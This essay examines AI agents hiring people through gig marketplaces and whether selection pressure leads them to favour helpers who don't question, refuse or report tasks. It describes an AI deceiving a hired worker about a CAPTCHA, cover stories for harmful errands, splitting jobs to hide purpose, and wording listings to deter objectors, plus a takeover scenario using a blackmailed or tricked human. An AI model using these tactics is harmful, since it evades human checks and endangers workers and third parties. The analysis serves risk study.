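# AI agents that hire people, and whether they favour helpers who do not ask questions

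## How AI agents give paid work to people

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, that it uses to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses the word for anyone who deploys an agent, from a shopper with a digital assistant to a firm with a customer-service bot. Agents can book a flight or write a program on their own, but they cannot carry a parcel across town. Since early 2026, they have been able to use marketplaces to find and pay people for such tasks.

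### What agents need people for

The most obvious reason for AI agents to hire people is that agents have no bodies. In *RentAHuman*, a company profile kept by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founder of a marketplace where agents hire people lists jobs that agents cannot do alone: recording household chores to train robots, photographing the inside of shops, picking up supplies and organising a local event. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that people can also provide senses that agents lack. For example, a courier can tell an agent whether food smells bad before delivering it.

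An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot show a passport at a post office counter or open a bank account in its own name. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian attorney points out that when somebody accepts a task posted by an agent, the contract still has to belong to someone, whether the developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Someone else also has to sign documents for the agent. When the start-up Andon Labs set up a shop in San Francisco for an agent to run, the company signed the three-year lease, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*.

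AI agents can hold a conversation by phone, but they may still need people for some tasks that involve a telephone. Many online services will only open an account for someone with their own number, and some calls go better with a human caller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found an automated system that had posted seven listings for people to ring a public library and report what they learned.

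Hiring also suits software. Shahidi, Rusak and their co-authors argue that agents make the tedious parts of using a market (searching, screening, collecting quotes, scheduling) take far less time and effort. They name freelance hiring among the markets where this should show early, because the pool of candidates is so large. An agent looking for a photographer can read thousands of profiles, while a person might stop after a dozen.

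### Four routes to a worker

The requester is the person or agent that posts a task. A helper here is a person who does a paid task for an agent.

The newest way for AI agents to hire people is through a marketplace with an interface made for agents. RentAHuman, by far the largest, was launched on 1 February 2026 by Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). A person can post a task there by filling in a web page. An agent can use programmatic posting, which means sending the task directly to the platform's software through either a conventional program interface (API) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. Each service publishes a list of the operations it offers and the inputs they need, and any agent that follows the standard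 can use them. Once an operator has connected RentAHuman's MCP server, an agent can search for a worker or post an errand the same way it opens a file.

One listing from February 2026, which Krook reproduces, asked for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings still come from people who run or use agents. Rival sites have few listings. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched three marketplaces on 31 May 2026 and got 980 records from RentAHuman, one from Human Pages and none from GoHireHumans. A Russian counterpart in the MCP directory Glama works similarly, with payment in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency.

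An agent can also use an ordinary gig platform through a browser, as a person would. According to Krook, a user of Fiverr or Upwork hands over card details or a login, and the agent then writes the messages, fills in the forms and makes the final payment. The worker sees a normal client account. In the best-known early case, a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 got a worker from the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. This route already overlaps with the agent marketplaces. MCP Playground's *human-dispatch-mcp MCP Server* describes a single connector that can send a task either to RentAHuman or to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a much older site for small online jobs.

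An AI agent can often go through a human intermediary instead of a marketplace. The nearest is its own user, whom it can ask to sign a form or read out a code. It can also write to a courier firm or temp agency, where a manager decides whom to send. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation from AI agents to humans as a separate category from delegation by humans to agents or between agents, and finds that current practice does not consider the welfare of the people given the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for tested rules on when an agent should stop and ask a person. It also lists questions that arise when that person is a hired stranger: who sets the wage, whether the worker agreed to have an agent as a client, and who is liable if the brief is unlawful. A stranger generally knows less than the user about what the agent is trying to achieve,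 because the stranger sees only the listing. When an agency chooses the worker, the agent is less able to act on any preference it might have about whom to hire.

The last route is long-term employment, and the main examples come from Andon Labs. When its agent-run café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). At the San Francisco shop, an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers in a similar way. Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and ordinary legal protection. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after Luna had to be reminded of a policy it had written. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires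 Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Unlike someone hired for a half-hour errand, an employee in such a shop has colleagues, a known employer and weeks in which to notice that something is odd.

### One task on RentAHuman, from posting to payment

In October 2026 the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler offered $70 for someone to stand in a square in central Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Pérez Colomé reports that someone did it. Weiler was a person trying out the site, but an agent would have followed much the same steps. Liteplo's published instructions for agents, which Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman* reproduces, include a sample listing for ten people to hold signs in Times Square for two hours at $75 each.

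An agent first needs an account to act through. It requests a short pairing code, its operator types the code into the site's dashboard, and the agent receives a key that lets it post tasks and send messages. The instructions don't require the operator for any later step. Searching is free and needs no key. The agent can filter profiles by skill, city, country and hourly rate, and read the reviews of anyone it finds.

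The agent can then message one person directly or post a "bounty", an advertised task open to applicants. A bounty must have a title, a description and a price, fixed or hourly. The requester may add a place, a deadline, special requirements and the number of people wanted, up to 500. There is no field for the task's purpose. Someone hired to hold a sign can read it, but someone hired to photograph a shopfront learns the purpose only if the requester includes it in the description.

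People then apply, usually more than the requester needs. Among 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February 2026, the median listing had drawn 29 applications. The agent reviews the applicants and accepts or rejects each one with a single command, and can attach a short message.

The helper does the job and sends proof. Someone hired to hold a sign would naturally send a photograph. Becher describes images with a timestamp or location data attached, which the agent can check without a human looking at them. Of the 779 task listings in YeckehZaare's sample, 57.8% asked for written confirmation, 37.1% for a photo and 30.9% for something that identified the worker personally. Slightly under half (48.5%) required any action in the physical world, so a good part of the demand on this market is for human accounts, names and opinions.

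The platform holds the requester's money in escrow until the requester accepts the task as done. RentAHuman's public page describes the sequence as prompt, match, proof and payment, with the requester reviewing the evidence before releasing the funds. According to Liteplo's instructions, an agent that hires somebody directly deposits the full sum in advance. If the agent neither releases the money nor opens a dispute, the platform pays the helper automatically two days after the deadline.

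That protection begins only when the requester accepts an application. In the February study by Mehta and Deshkumar, one of the two researchers tested the process as a worker by applying for a small job, following an Instagram page as the listing asked and sending in a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application, and the researcher was not paid. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no workers. Requesters can close a listing by hand whether or not they have hired anyone, so the "completed" label on this site is weak evidence that a job took place.

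The headline figures should be read with the same caution. In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile is only a sign-up, which is free. The most useful comparison is from March, when the site had about 590,000 registered workers and Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500, as Becher reports. Even if a different person did each job, fewer than 1% of registered workers had done one. Sign-ups have also slowed. The total passed half a million within two weeks of launch, and the attorney writing for JURIST put it at 776,000 in July, only about 11,000 below the December figure.

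Task counts can also mislead. In February the homepage showed 12,049 bounties, but Mehta and Deshkumar could retrieve only 303 listings. Those listings offered 12,049 places in total, so the site was apparently counting places. There does seem to be a surplus of labour. Becher relates that a *Wired* reporter heard nothing from agents, even after cutting the asking rate to $5 an hour.

### Ratings, acceptance rates and rehiring

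Gig platforms help requesters choose among many applicants, mainly by using information from past jobs, such as ratings. After a job, the requester scores the worker, typically out of five stars, and may leave a written comment. The platform shows the average score on the worker's profile and often uses it to order search results, so a few bad scores can push a worker down to where few requesters look. New workers have no score and may take jobs they would otherwise decline in order to get one.

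"Acceptance rate" can mean two things. On ride-hailing and delivery apps, it is the share of offered jobs that a worker takes. Turning down a job lowers the rate, whatever the reason, and some apps give better offers to workers with a high rate. On Mechanical Turk, it is the share of a worker's finished tasks that requesters have approved, which is better called an approval rate. A requester there can reject work, leaving the worker unpaid, and can close a task to everyone whose approval rate is below a chosen threshold. Those workers may never see the task.

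A requester who was happy with somebody can rehire that person without comparing applicants, and freelance sites such as Upwork make this easy. A returning client gives the worker income without hours of unpaid applications, which is a good reason to keep the client satisfied. A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless the software around it stores a record, so an agent can build up a list of favourite helpers only if it keeps notes on them. Without notes, it has only the platform's records to go on.

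RentAHuman has reviews and direct messages, so an agent can choose helpers by reputation and rehire those it has used before. In his instructions for agents, Liteplo advises them to check reviews before hiring. The search filters that Open Skill Index reproduces do not include a minimum score, so the agent has to read the reviews and judge for itself. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to read every review and compare every attribute, where people would use rules of thumb. A remark such as "asked a lot of questions before starting", which most people would skim past, could then affect whom the agent hires.

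Scores and rates also don't record why something happened. A person who overslept can get the same mark as one who walked away because the errand looked like stalking. If agents choose people by how reliably they finish tasks, will they come to prefer those who do not ask what a task is for and do not refuse or report it, even when nobody has told the agents to do so? If so, what could the platforms do about it?

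## Kinds of compliance, and when a hired person is a safeguard

A compliant helper is someone unlikely to question, refuse or report a task, for whatever reason. The definition leaves out motive because an agent that looks only at results cannot observe it. Compliance also depends on the task. Someone who carries any parcel without comment may still refuse when a client asks for a neighbour's alarm code.

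Motives matter to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. Suppose an agent whose principal is planning a burglary advertises for someone to photograph a warehouse's staff entrance at closing time on five evenings. Five people could take the job and send in the same photos, each for a different reason.

### Five people who take the same job

One of them cannot find out what the photos are for, because the listing does not say and the client does not answer messages. This person needs information, such as a stated purpose and the principal's name. Workers on RentAHuman often lack even basic facts about the client. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site's data described the poster as "human" on 300 of 303 listings, including every listing submitted through the program interfaces, so a worker could not tell a person from an automated system. In criminal law, a person used in this way is called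 an "innocent agent". Krook gives the old case of Saunders, who poisoned an apple and handed it to his wife. She ate part and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not.

Another helper could ask but doesn't, out of habit or haste, or from worry that questions will annoy the client. A fuller listing may not help much, since this person might not read it. It would help more to make questions easy and normal, so that nobody loses a job by asking one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a related problem that aviation researchers named the "authority gradient": when the gap in rank or experience is too wide, the junior person keeps quiet about a concern. A gig worker's client may have no rank, but controls the payment and the review. The law, however, gives workers a reason to ask. Krook argues that a worker who suspects a crime and takes a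 "don't ask questions" approach may be wilfully ignorant, which can be enough for the guilty mind that a conviction requires.

A more careful person asks what the photos are for, but accepts any answer, such as the agent's reply that they are for a security review. More explanation from the same client doesn't help, because the client can make it up. This person needs a way to check the answer, such as a verified company name or a way to phone the warehouse. The threat of prosecution probably adds little, since on Krook's account a mistaken belief that nothing criminal is going on can protect a worker much as ignorance does.

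These three are all unwitting helpers: none of them knows what the task is for. The remaining two do know.

One of these people guesses that a burglary is coming and doesn't mind, so telling them the purpose achieves nothing. The remaining options are to block the listing before anyone sees it, remove the person from the platform, or make the likely penalty outweigh the fee. A knowing helper can be liable. Krook's example is someone who gives firearms training after hearing from an agent that "their human" wants to rob a bank.

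The last person objects but needs the money. Information wouldn't help them either. They could refuse more easily if they were paid for time already spent, were protected from a bad rating, or had enough other work. A confidential way to report would also help, because they could use it without giving up the fee. A typical listing draws 29 applicants, so anyone who turns it down can be fairly sure that somebody else will take the money.

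People do not stay neatly in one of these positions. Someone who is behind on the rent may find it easier not to wonder what the photos are for, and their need for money then looks like a lack of curiosity. In all five cases, the agent sees an accepted job, a set of photos and no awkward messages.

### Why a reliable helper is not necessarily a compliant one

Reliability means doing the agreed job properly and on time. A courier who delivers a sealed parcel without asking why is doing the job well, since questioning every customer about every parcel would be slow and rather intrusive.

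*Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory. It means the range of instructions that people carry out without examining them once they have accepted somebody's authority. Everyone who works for others has such a zone, and for a courier it includes delivering most parcels. The paper mainly discusses AI agents that pass instructions along a chain without thinking. It recommends that they learn to notice when a request breaks no rule but is still doubtful enough to challenge. That is a sensible standard for people too. A courier doesn't need to be suspicious of every parcel, but it would be good if they noticed obvious signs that one is dangerous.

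A worker can be reliable without being compliant, like a pharmacist who rings the doctor about a dose ten times too high, or compliant without being reliable, like someone who agrees to anything and forgets half of it. The difference shows only when a task gives some reason for doubt. On an ordinary errand, compliant and conscientious workers do the same thing, so a hundred finished errands are good evidence of reliability but almost no evidence of compliance. An agent that prefers workers with long, clean records has therefore not yet shown that it prefers people who keep quiet. To show that, it would have to pass over an equally good worker who had asked a question or turned down something dubious.

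### Three conditions for a safeguard

A hired person is a safeguard against a harmful plan if they can see enough to suspect harm, can refuse and bear the consequences, and can tell someone who will act. One way to test whether each condition is needed is to remove it and keep the other two.

A worker who lacks only sight may have savings, a good lawyer and the number of an attentive police officer, but will still photograph the warehouse door because nothing seems wrong. Similarly, Saunders's wife could have kept the apple but had no reason to. The condition requires only suspicion, since few people could prove what a client intends.

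Suppose that a cleaner realises a client wants her to copy papers from a tenant's desk. She knows whom to tell, and they would listen. But her rent is due, and the platform suspends people who cancel, so she copies the papers and means to report it afterwards. By then the copies are gone, and reporting the client means reporting herself too. A late report can still stop a plan that takes months, but the ability to refuse matters most when the harm comes quickly or cannot be undone.

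If the missing condition is someone who will act, the worker sees the problem and turns the job down at no loss, but the agent then accepts the next applicant. A refusal that nobody hears about delays the agent by perhaps an hour. Having someone to tell is not enough either, because that person must also act. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) recounts how Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997 about unsound forensic tests. They ignored the letters while innocent people were in prison, and the scandal came out only in 1998.

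All three conditions depend at least as much on a worker's surroundings as on character. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, argues that handing work to people has strained security less than handing it to software because people come with "accountability mechanisms that took institutions centuries to build". They are responsible for what they do by default, they work at a pace that meetings and audits can follow, and they tend to show when a task is beyond them. The paper also acknowledges that people can still be a risk, through insider threats and groupthink, for example. However, much of this accountability depends on having a workplace, such as the agent-run café. Somebody who accepts a half-hour errand from a stranger is still responsible for it, but has no colleagues nearby to ask.

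### Three invented cases

An agent hires a woman to buy forty red umbrellas and leave them open on a beach at dawn because the principal wants a photograph. The errand is odd but harmless. If she asked about it, she would get a true answer and carry on, and since no harm follows if she doesn't ask, it would be silly to call her a failed safeguard. A person who meets all three conditions should let this job through. Oddness shouldn't be treated as a sign of harm, particularly on a marketplace where people deliver a cold Pepsi to a stranger at exactly 19:30. Harmless odd jobs may still create a problem, because workers who do a lot of them could reasonably stop finding odd jobs suspicious.

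In another listing, an agent offers $200 to anyone who will follow a named woman home from work and send back her address. Anyone who reads the listing can see that the task is harmful, so it meets the condition of sight. The only people likely to take it are those who don't mind the harm and those who badly need $200. Most readers will scroll past, but that kind of refusal protects the woman only if every reader does the same. A single reader could protect her by reporting the listing to a platform that takes it down, so her safety depends almost entirely on whether somebody will act.

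The third case is a harmful task with a plausible cover story. An agent pays a man to receive parcels at home, relabel them and post them abroad. The goods were bought with stolen cards, but the agent tells him that a small online shop saves on shipping this way. The man is careful and asks who the shop is, why it doesn't post the goods itself and whether this is legal. The agent answers each question fluently. He could easily refuse, and he would call the police if he were worried, but nothing worries him.

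He questioned the task, so he does not count as a compliant helper, but he is not a safeguard either. An agent that can tell a convincing story has less to gain from avoiding people who ask questions, because their questions don't hinder it much. Compliant helpers are therefore most worrying where good cover stories are hard to find, or where the agent will not lie. An honest agent with a harmful task can hire only people who never ask about it or people who hear the truth and agree anyway.

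### When one helper is enough

Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early statement of the worry in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). The chapter considers a mind that thinks far faster than any human but can act on the world only through people, who are slow by comparison. Such a mind would look for the quickest way to get faster tools of its own.

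Yudkowsky sketches one possible route. The system works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, then emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order and deliver by courier. Next it looks online for anyone it can pay, blackmail or trick with a good enough story into mixing the vials. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on, in a process that might take a week.

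The plan requires a person to do about an afternoon's work. Payment would recruit someone who doesn't mind the task, or someone who does but needs the money. A background story would recruit someone who accepts any answer. Blackmail takes away a person's ability to refuse. The plan needs only one such person out of everybody online, so it hardly matters that most people would say no.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was speculative. He warns in the chapter that each added detail makes a story less likely as a whole, even when it makes the story more convincing, and he describes the route as merely one he had thought of. The scenario depends mostly on the molecular machine, which has to do everything that would otherwise take a workforce. The point about people requires fewer assumptions and applies to any plan in which the human share is small, quick and easy to explain.

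Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky sorts proposals for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate, and calls those that need everyone "unworkable" because one defector can defeat them. Relying on people to refuse a harmful errand has the same weakness whenever one helper is enough to carry it out.

### When a plan needs many people

Unlike mixing vials, most large undertakings need many people. An agent that wanted to set up a secret laboratory with today's technology would need someone to sign a lease, people to deliver and install the equipment, technicians to run it and a firm to take away the waste. They would come and go for months. Any of them might ask an awkward question, mention the place to a friend or fail to turn up. They would also notice things outside their instructions, such as a smell or a locked room. The agent would have trouble predicting which of them would cause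 a problem.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, notes that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and calls this need "a natural check". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems internally, likewise observes that traditional coups needed numerous conspirators. Both documents raise the concern that AI could do the work of those people and so make them unnecessary. An agent that has to hire people still needs their cooperation, so the check ought to apply for as long as that need lasts.

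A plan with one helper fails only if everyone who hears of it refuses. With fifty helpers, the agent has the weakness that Yudkowsky found in unanimous strategies, because the plan may fail if any one of them talks to the right person.

### The arithmetic, and what it assumes

The risk to an agent that someone will raise an alarm could grow quickly as it hires more helpers. If each of *n* helpers independently has a chance *p* of raising an alarm, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 40% for ten helpers and 92% for fifty.

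The same calculation applies to an agent that needs only one person. If one person in twenty would agree to a harmful errand, an agent that approaches fifty people has a 92% chance of finding at least one who will. Approaching that many people is risky for the agent only if those who refuse also report it.

The 5% is an illustration and could be badly wrong. Grimes built a similar model to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret, using three exposed scandals to estimate the yearly chance that any one person would leak. His estimate was about 4 in a million for the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, and nearly the same for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. For the FBI's forensic tests it was about 245 in a million. Even at the FBI rate, a group of fifty people would have only just over a 1% chance of exposure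 within a year in the model.

These estimates are deliberately low. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing the secret, which lowers the rate per person. The insiders also had careers to protect, while a gig worker owes the client very little. But they generally knew far more about what was going on than someone hired to photograph a door. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable, which offers little reassurance about an agent that needs only thirty.

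Even that conclusion is disputed. *Do conspiracies tend to fail* calls the study "seriously flawed in multiple ways" and adds that nobody knows how many conspiracies succeed. All three scandals that Grimes used had come to light. Records of exposed plots are evidence that insiders sometimes talk, but they can't be used to work out how often insiders keep quiet for good.

Independence is a larger problem for the many-helpers argument than the exact value of *p*. Suppose an agent tells all its helpers the same cover story. Nine times out of ten, the story is convincing and nobody raises an alarm. The tenth time, it is clumsy and each helper has a 50% chance of raising one. On average, a helper still raises an alarm 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one alarm is about 10% with either ten or fifty helpers. The extra forty people add almost nothing because they all hear the same story,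 and when it is convincing, none of them raises an alarm.

Helpers can also affect one another. A RentAHuman listing may ask for up to 500 people, and someone who sees that hundreds of others have been hired may assume that one of them will speak up if anything is wrong. *Accountable partial understanding* lists this diffusion of responsibility among the old problems of delegating to people. But if helpers are in contact, one worried person can alert the rest, which works against the agent. This is easier in a shop with regular staff than among strangers who each answered an advertisement. An agent can lower *p* directly by splitting the job so that each helper sees less of it.

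An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. If one alarm in five leads to action, each helper has a 1% chance of stopping the plan, and fifty helpers together have about a 40% chance instead of 92%.

Selection could lower the rate further. A 5% average may hide big differences between people. For example, one person in ten might raise an alarm half the time, while the other nine never would. An agent that hires at random would still face the original 40% and 92% chances of an alarm. If the agent avoids nine out of ten of the people who might speak up, the rate falls to about 0.55% per helper, and fifty helpers give a 24% chance of an alarm. It would take roughly 465 helpers to bring the chance back to 92%. To do this, the agent would need some sign, before hiring, of who is likely to speak up.

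## Why optimisation might favour helpers who do not ask questions

An agent can end up with helpers who don't ask questions even if it never looks for that trait. Suppose it stops using anyone whose jobs run late. People who ask questions tend to finish later because they wait for answers, so the agent's regular helpers would increasingly be people who don't ask. This is an example of selection pressure, which means any process that makes agents more likely to hire, keep or rehire helpers with a given trait, whether or not anyone intends it.

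The argument that selection pressure favours compliant helpers has five premises:

1. Developers and principals judge agents by the tasks they finish.
2. A helper's questions and refusals take up time or lose the task.
3. Helpers differ in how often they question or refuse.
4. Agents or platforms can detect this difference, or can reward it without detecting it.
5. Nothing in the agent's objective gives any value to being questioned.

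If all five are true, the people hired will increasingly be compliant ones, even if no agent deceives anybody. An agent that only ever ordered harmless errands could build up a list of helpers who never ask questions, and a later principal with worse aims could use the same list. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, a mind that already has a dangerous plan looks for a willing stranger.

Developers mostly test whether agents complete tasks. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, points out that earlier shopping benchmarks score task success and don't isolate which of the acceptable options an agent prefers. An agent could get full marks on such a benchmark while always choosing the same sort of worker. It is less clear whether questions count against a helper, because they have benefits as well as drawbacks.

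### What a question is worth to the agent

A simple model helps here. Suppose an agent gives each applicant *i* a score:

score = V·a − w − c·q + b·q

Suppose two applicants would be paid the same wage and are equally likely to complete the task. The one who asks more questions loses out exactly when the drawbacks of a question, mostly delay, outweigh the benefit of the errors it catches, as measured by the agent's objective.

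For example, suppose two applicants for a task worth $100 each charge $25 and have a 90% chance of finishing. One asks a question on 5% of jobs and the other on 50%. If a question costs $4 and saves $1, the quiet applicant scores $64.85 and the questioner $63.50. An agent that always takes the highest score will hire the quiet applicant every time, even though the gap is only $1.35. If a question saved $6 instead, the questioner would win by 90 cents.

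Refusals lower the score through *a*. An applicant who turns down one job in twenty that the other applicant would have done loses $5 on this task, nearly four times the penalty for asking questions.

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which an agent calls on a person the same way it calls on software. It lists refusal, negotiation and unpredictable delay among the ways people differ from software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* includes slow work and failure to respond among the reasons for an agent to move a job to somebody else. A helper waiting for an answer to a question would look slow unless the agent allowed for the wait. But Tang and colleagues also want the agent to begin by telling the person the goal of the task, which a RentAHuman listing doesn't have to include.

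The main objection to the second premise is that questions improve honest work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that acting too early on an ambiguous request can cause irreversible mistakes. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small language model learned to ask a simulated user questions before starting a software task. It achieved 88% of what was possible with complete instructions, matching GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. In both papers an AI system asks and the user answers, but a courier with half an address has much the same problem. When mistakes are expensive and answers are quick, *b* could easily be larger than *c*.

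This evidence is about practical questions, such as which door to photograph. Questions about purpose, such as why anyone wants photos of a staff entrance, have different effects depending on the errand. On an honest errand, such a question takes little effort to answer, and the answer may help. A helper who knows that the photos are for an insurance claim will take close-ups of the damage. On a harmful errand, a truthful answer could lose the helper or lead to a report, so *c* may approach the value of the whole task. The question might also protect the owner of the warehouse, but that adds nothing to *b* unless the agent's objective includes the owner's interests. The model therefore predicts little drift on honest work, or even drift towards questioners, and a strong drift towards compliance on harmful work.

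People who ask nothing may also be careless or dishonest. They may not have read the listing, or they may intend to send an old photo. In the example, the questioner scores higher if the quiet applicant is even two percentage points less likely to finish. An agent that selects on results would then favour the people who ask. However, it can count only the failures it notices. If an old photo passes its check, the agent records the job as finished, and the dishonest helper looks both fast and reliable.

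### Direct choice among applicants

An agent could most directly favour helpers who do not ask questions by comparing applicants and avoiding those who seem likely to ask, but this is hard to judge before hiring. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which models competition on gig platforms, notes that clients cannot directly see even a worker's true quality in advance, so they rely on signs such as price, profile and past reviews. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman profiles show identity badges and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, in addition to the details an agent can search by. None of this shows whether a worker would ask what a parcel contains.

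If an applicant asks a question before being hired, the agent can read it and accept someone else. A person who waits until halfway through the job to ask gives no such warning. Choosing directly among applicants would therefore tend to exclude those who ask early, when questions are easiest for everyone to deal with.

The closest evidence on whom AI agents choose comes from *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model picked a partner for a task from six other AI agents. The model was told that the candidates differed only in personality. In 150 trials it chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open-minded one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times. It never chose the agreeable candidate, either in those trials or in another 225 where the choosing model had a personality of its own.

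When the task was analytical, the model picked the neurotic candidate in 37% of trials, usually because it expected that candidate to spot flaws and double-check assumptions. This counts against the idea that agents generally prefer agreeable helpers. But the description of the model's favourite, the conscientious candidate, included the words "reliably finishes what it starts", which is what an agent would look for if the argument is right. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made all the choices, and none of the tasks gave a candidate a reason to object.

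Agents may also pass over people who ask questions simply because they take longer to accept a job. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals and building services for customers from other AI agents. Every model they tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and they estimated that replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If agents hire people in this way, someone who writes "What are the photos for?" may lose the job to someone who writes "I can start tonight".

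All the sellers in that market were software, and the models date from 2025, so newer agents dealing with people may wait longer. The effect also depends on how a platform delivers applications. If an agent checks a listing once a day and sees all the applications together, a ten-minute delay makes little difference.

### Wording that makes doubters stay away

A requester can also influence who applies through the wording of the listing. In the classic account, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asks why email scammers who invent the rest of their story do not also invent a less suspicious location. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country.

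In Herley's explanation, sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, which is wasted if the person backs out before paying. The scammer would do best to correspond only with the most gullible people, but can't tell in advance who they are. An absurd story helps because almost everyone else ignores it. A more believable email would attract more replies and more victims, but Herley argues that it would make less money.

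In the model, a person who pays brings a net gain of *G*, a person who does not pay costs *C*, and *d* is the share of the population who would pay. Pursuing everyone yields *d*·*G* − (1 − *d*)·*C* per person on average, which is positive only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who pursues everyone profits only if the gain from each victim is more than 99 times the cost of each failure. Otherwise the scammer needs a filter, which has to become stricter as victims become rarer. Herley works through a case in which the gain is nine times the cost and the scammer, given a random victim and a random non-victim, can tell which is the victim 90% of the time. If 10% of people are potential victims, the scammer profits most by pursuing about 82% of those victims. If only 1% are, the figure falls to 34%, because finding the rest would take too many wasted conversations.

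The same inequality can describe hiring. Let *d* be the share of people who would do a task without objecting, *G* the net gain when someone does it, and *C* the cost of dealing with someone who objects. For an honest errand with *G* = $75 and *C* = $5, approaching everyone pays as long as *d* is above about 6%, so the agent has little reason to deter anyone.

Now suppose the task is harmful, one objector in ten reports it, and each report costs the principal $2,000. The average cost of an objector rises to $205, and approaching everyone pays only if more than 73% would do the job quietly. A listing that offers quick cash for a "discreet" person who "doesn't need the backstory" might then be worthwhile even if it drives away most applicants, since a typical RentAHuman listing attracts many more people than it needs.

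An agent could arrive at this wording without understanding why it works, by trying several versions and keeping whichever causes the least trouble. Effective reporting strengthens the incentive to avoid people who might object, because their reports then cause the agent more trouble. But suspicious wording is easier for a platform to notice, and it may attract people who are unreliable in other ways.

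Herley's paper is an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, and language models have since weakened one of its main assumptions. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that a single scammer can now run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. When conversations take so little effort, it makes sense to pursue more sceptical people with subtler stories. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar similarly warns people who feel safe because they would never fall for the Nigerian email. This has already begun. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for several kinds of fraud, including long romantic conversations, until OpenAI disrupted it.

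An AI agent can answer questions from the people it hires with little time or effort, so it has less reason to avoid people who ask them. But a helper who refuses the task or reports it can still stop the agent from finishing it, so an agent whose task is hard to disguise still has a reason to screen out people who ask questions.

Herley also suggests spoiling the filter by adding people who look gullible but aren't. When real victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of 1,000. The equivalent on a hiring site would be decoy applicants who accept a suspicious job without comment and then report it.

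### Ratings and rehiring

Selection can also build up after hiring, through the records of past jobs. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents favour products with more ratings and higher average ratings. If agents choose people the same way, a small early advantage will grow, because each job brings a rating that makes the next job more likely. Someone who turns down doubtful jobs collects ratings more slowly, even if nobody gives them a low rating.

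Agents may not read these records as closely as Shahidi and colleagues expect. Bansal and colleagues found that most models in the simulated market contacted only a few of the available businesses. An agent that searches so little might never see an old review that mentions a helper's questions, but it could still respond to the average score, which a requester irritated by those questions may have lowered.

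Rehiring has a stronger effect because it repeats. Suppose an agent has a list of 100 helpers, of whom 60 are compliant and 40 ask questions. After each round of jobs, it invites back 90% of the compliant helpers and 60% of the questioners. The ratio of compliant helpers to questioners starts at 1.5 and grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, each round. After five rounds the ratio is about 11.4, and the list has shrunk to fewer than 40 people, of whom 92% are compliant and only about three ask questions.

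The agent would probably replace the people it dropped. If the replacements come from the same population, 60% of them will be compliant, which slows the drift. The compliant share then reaches 81% after five rounds and levels off at about 86%.

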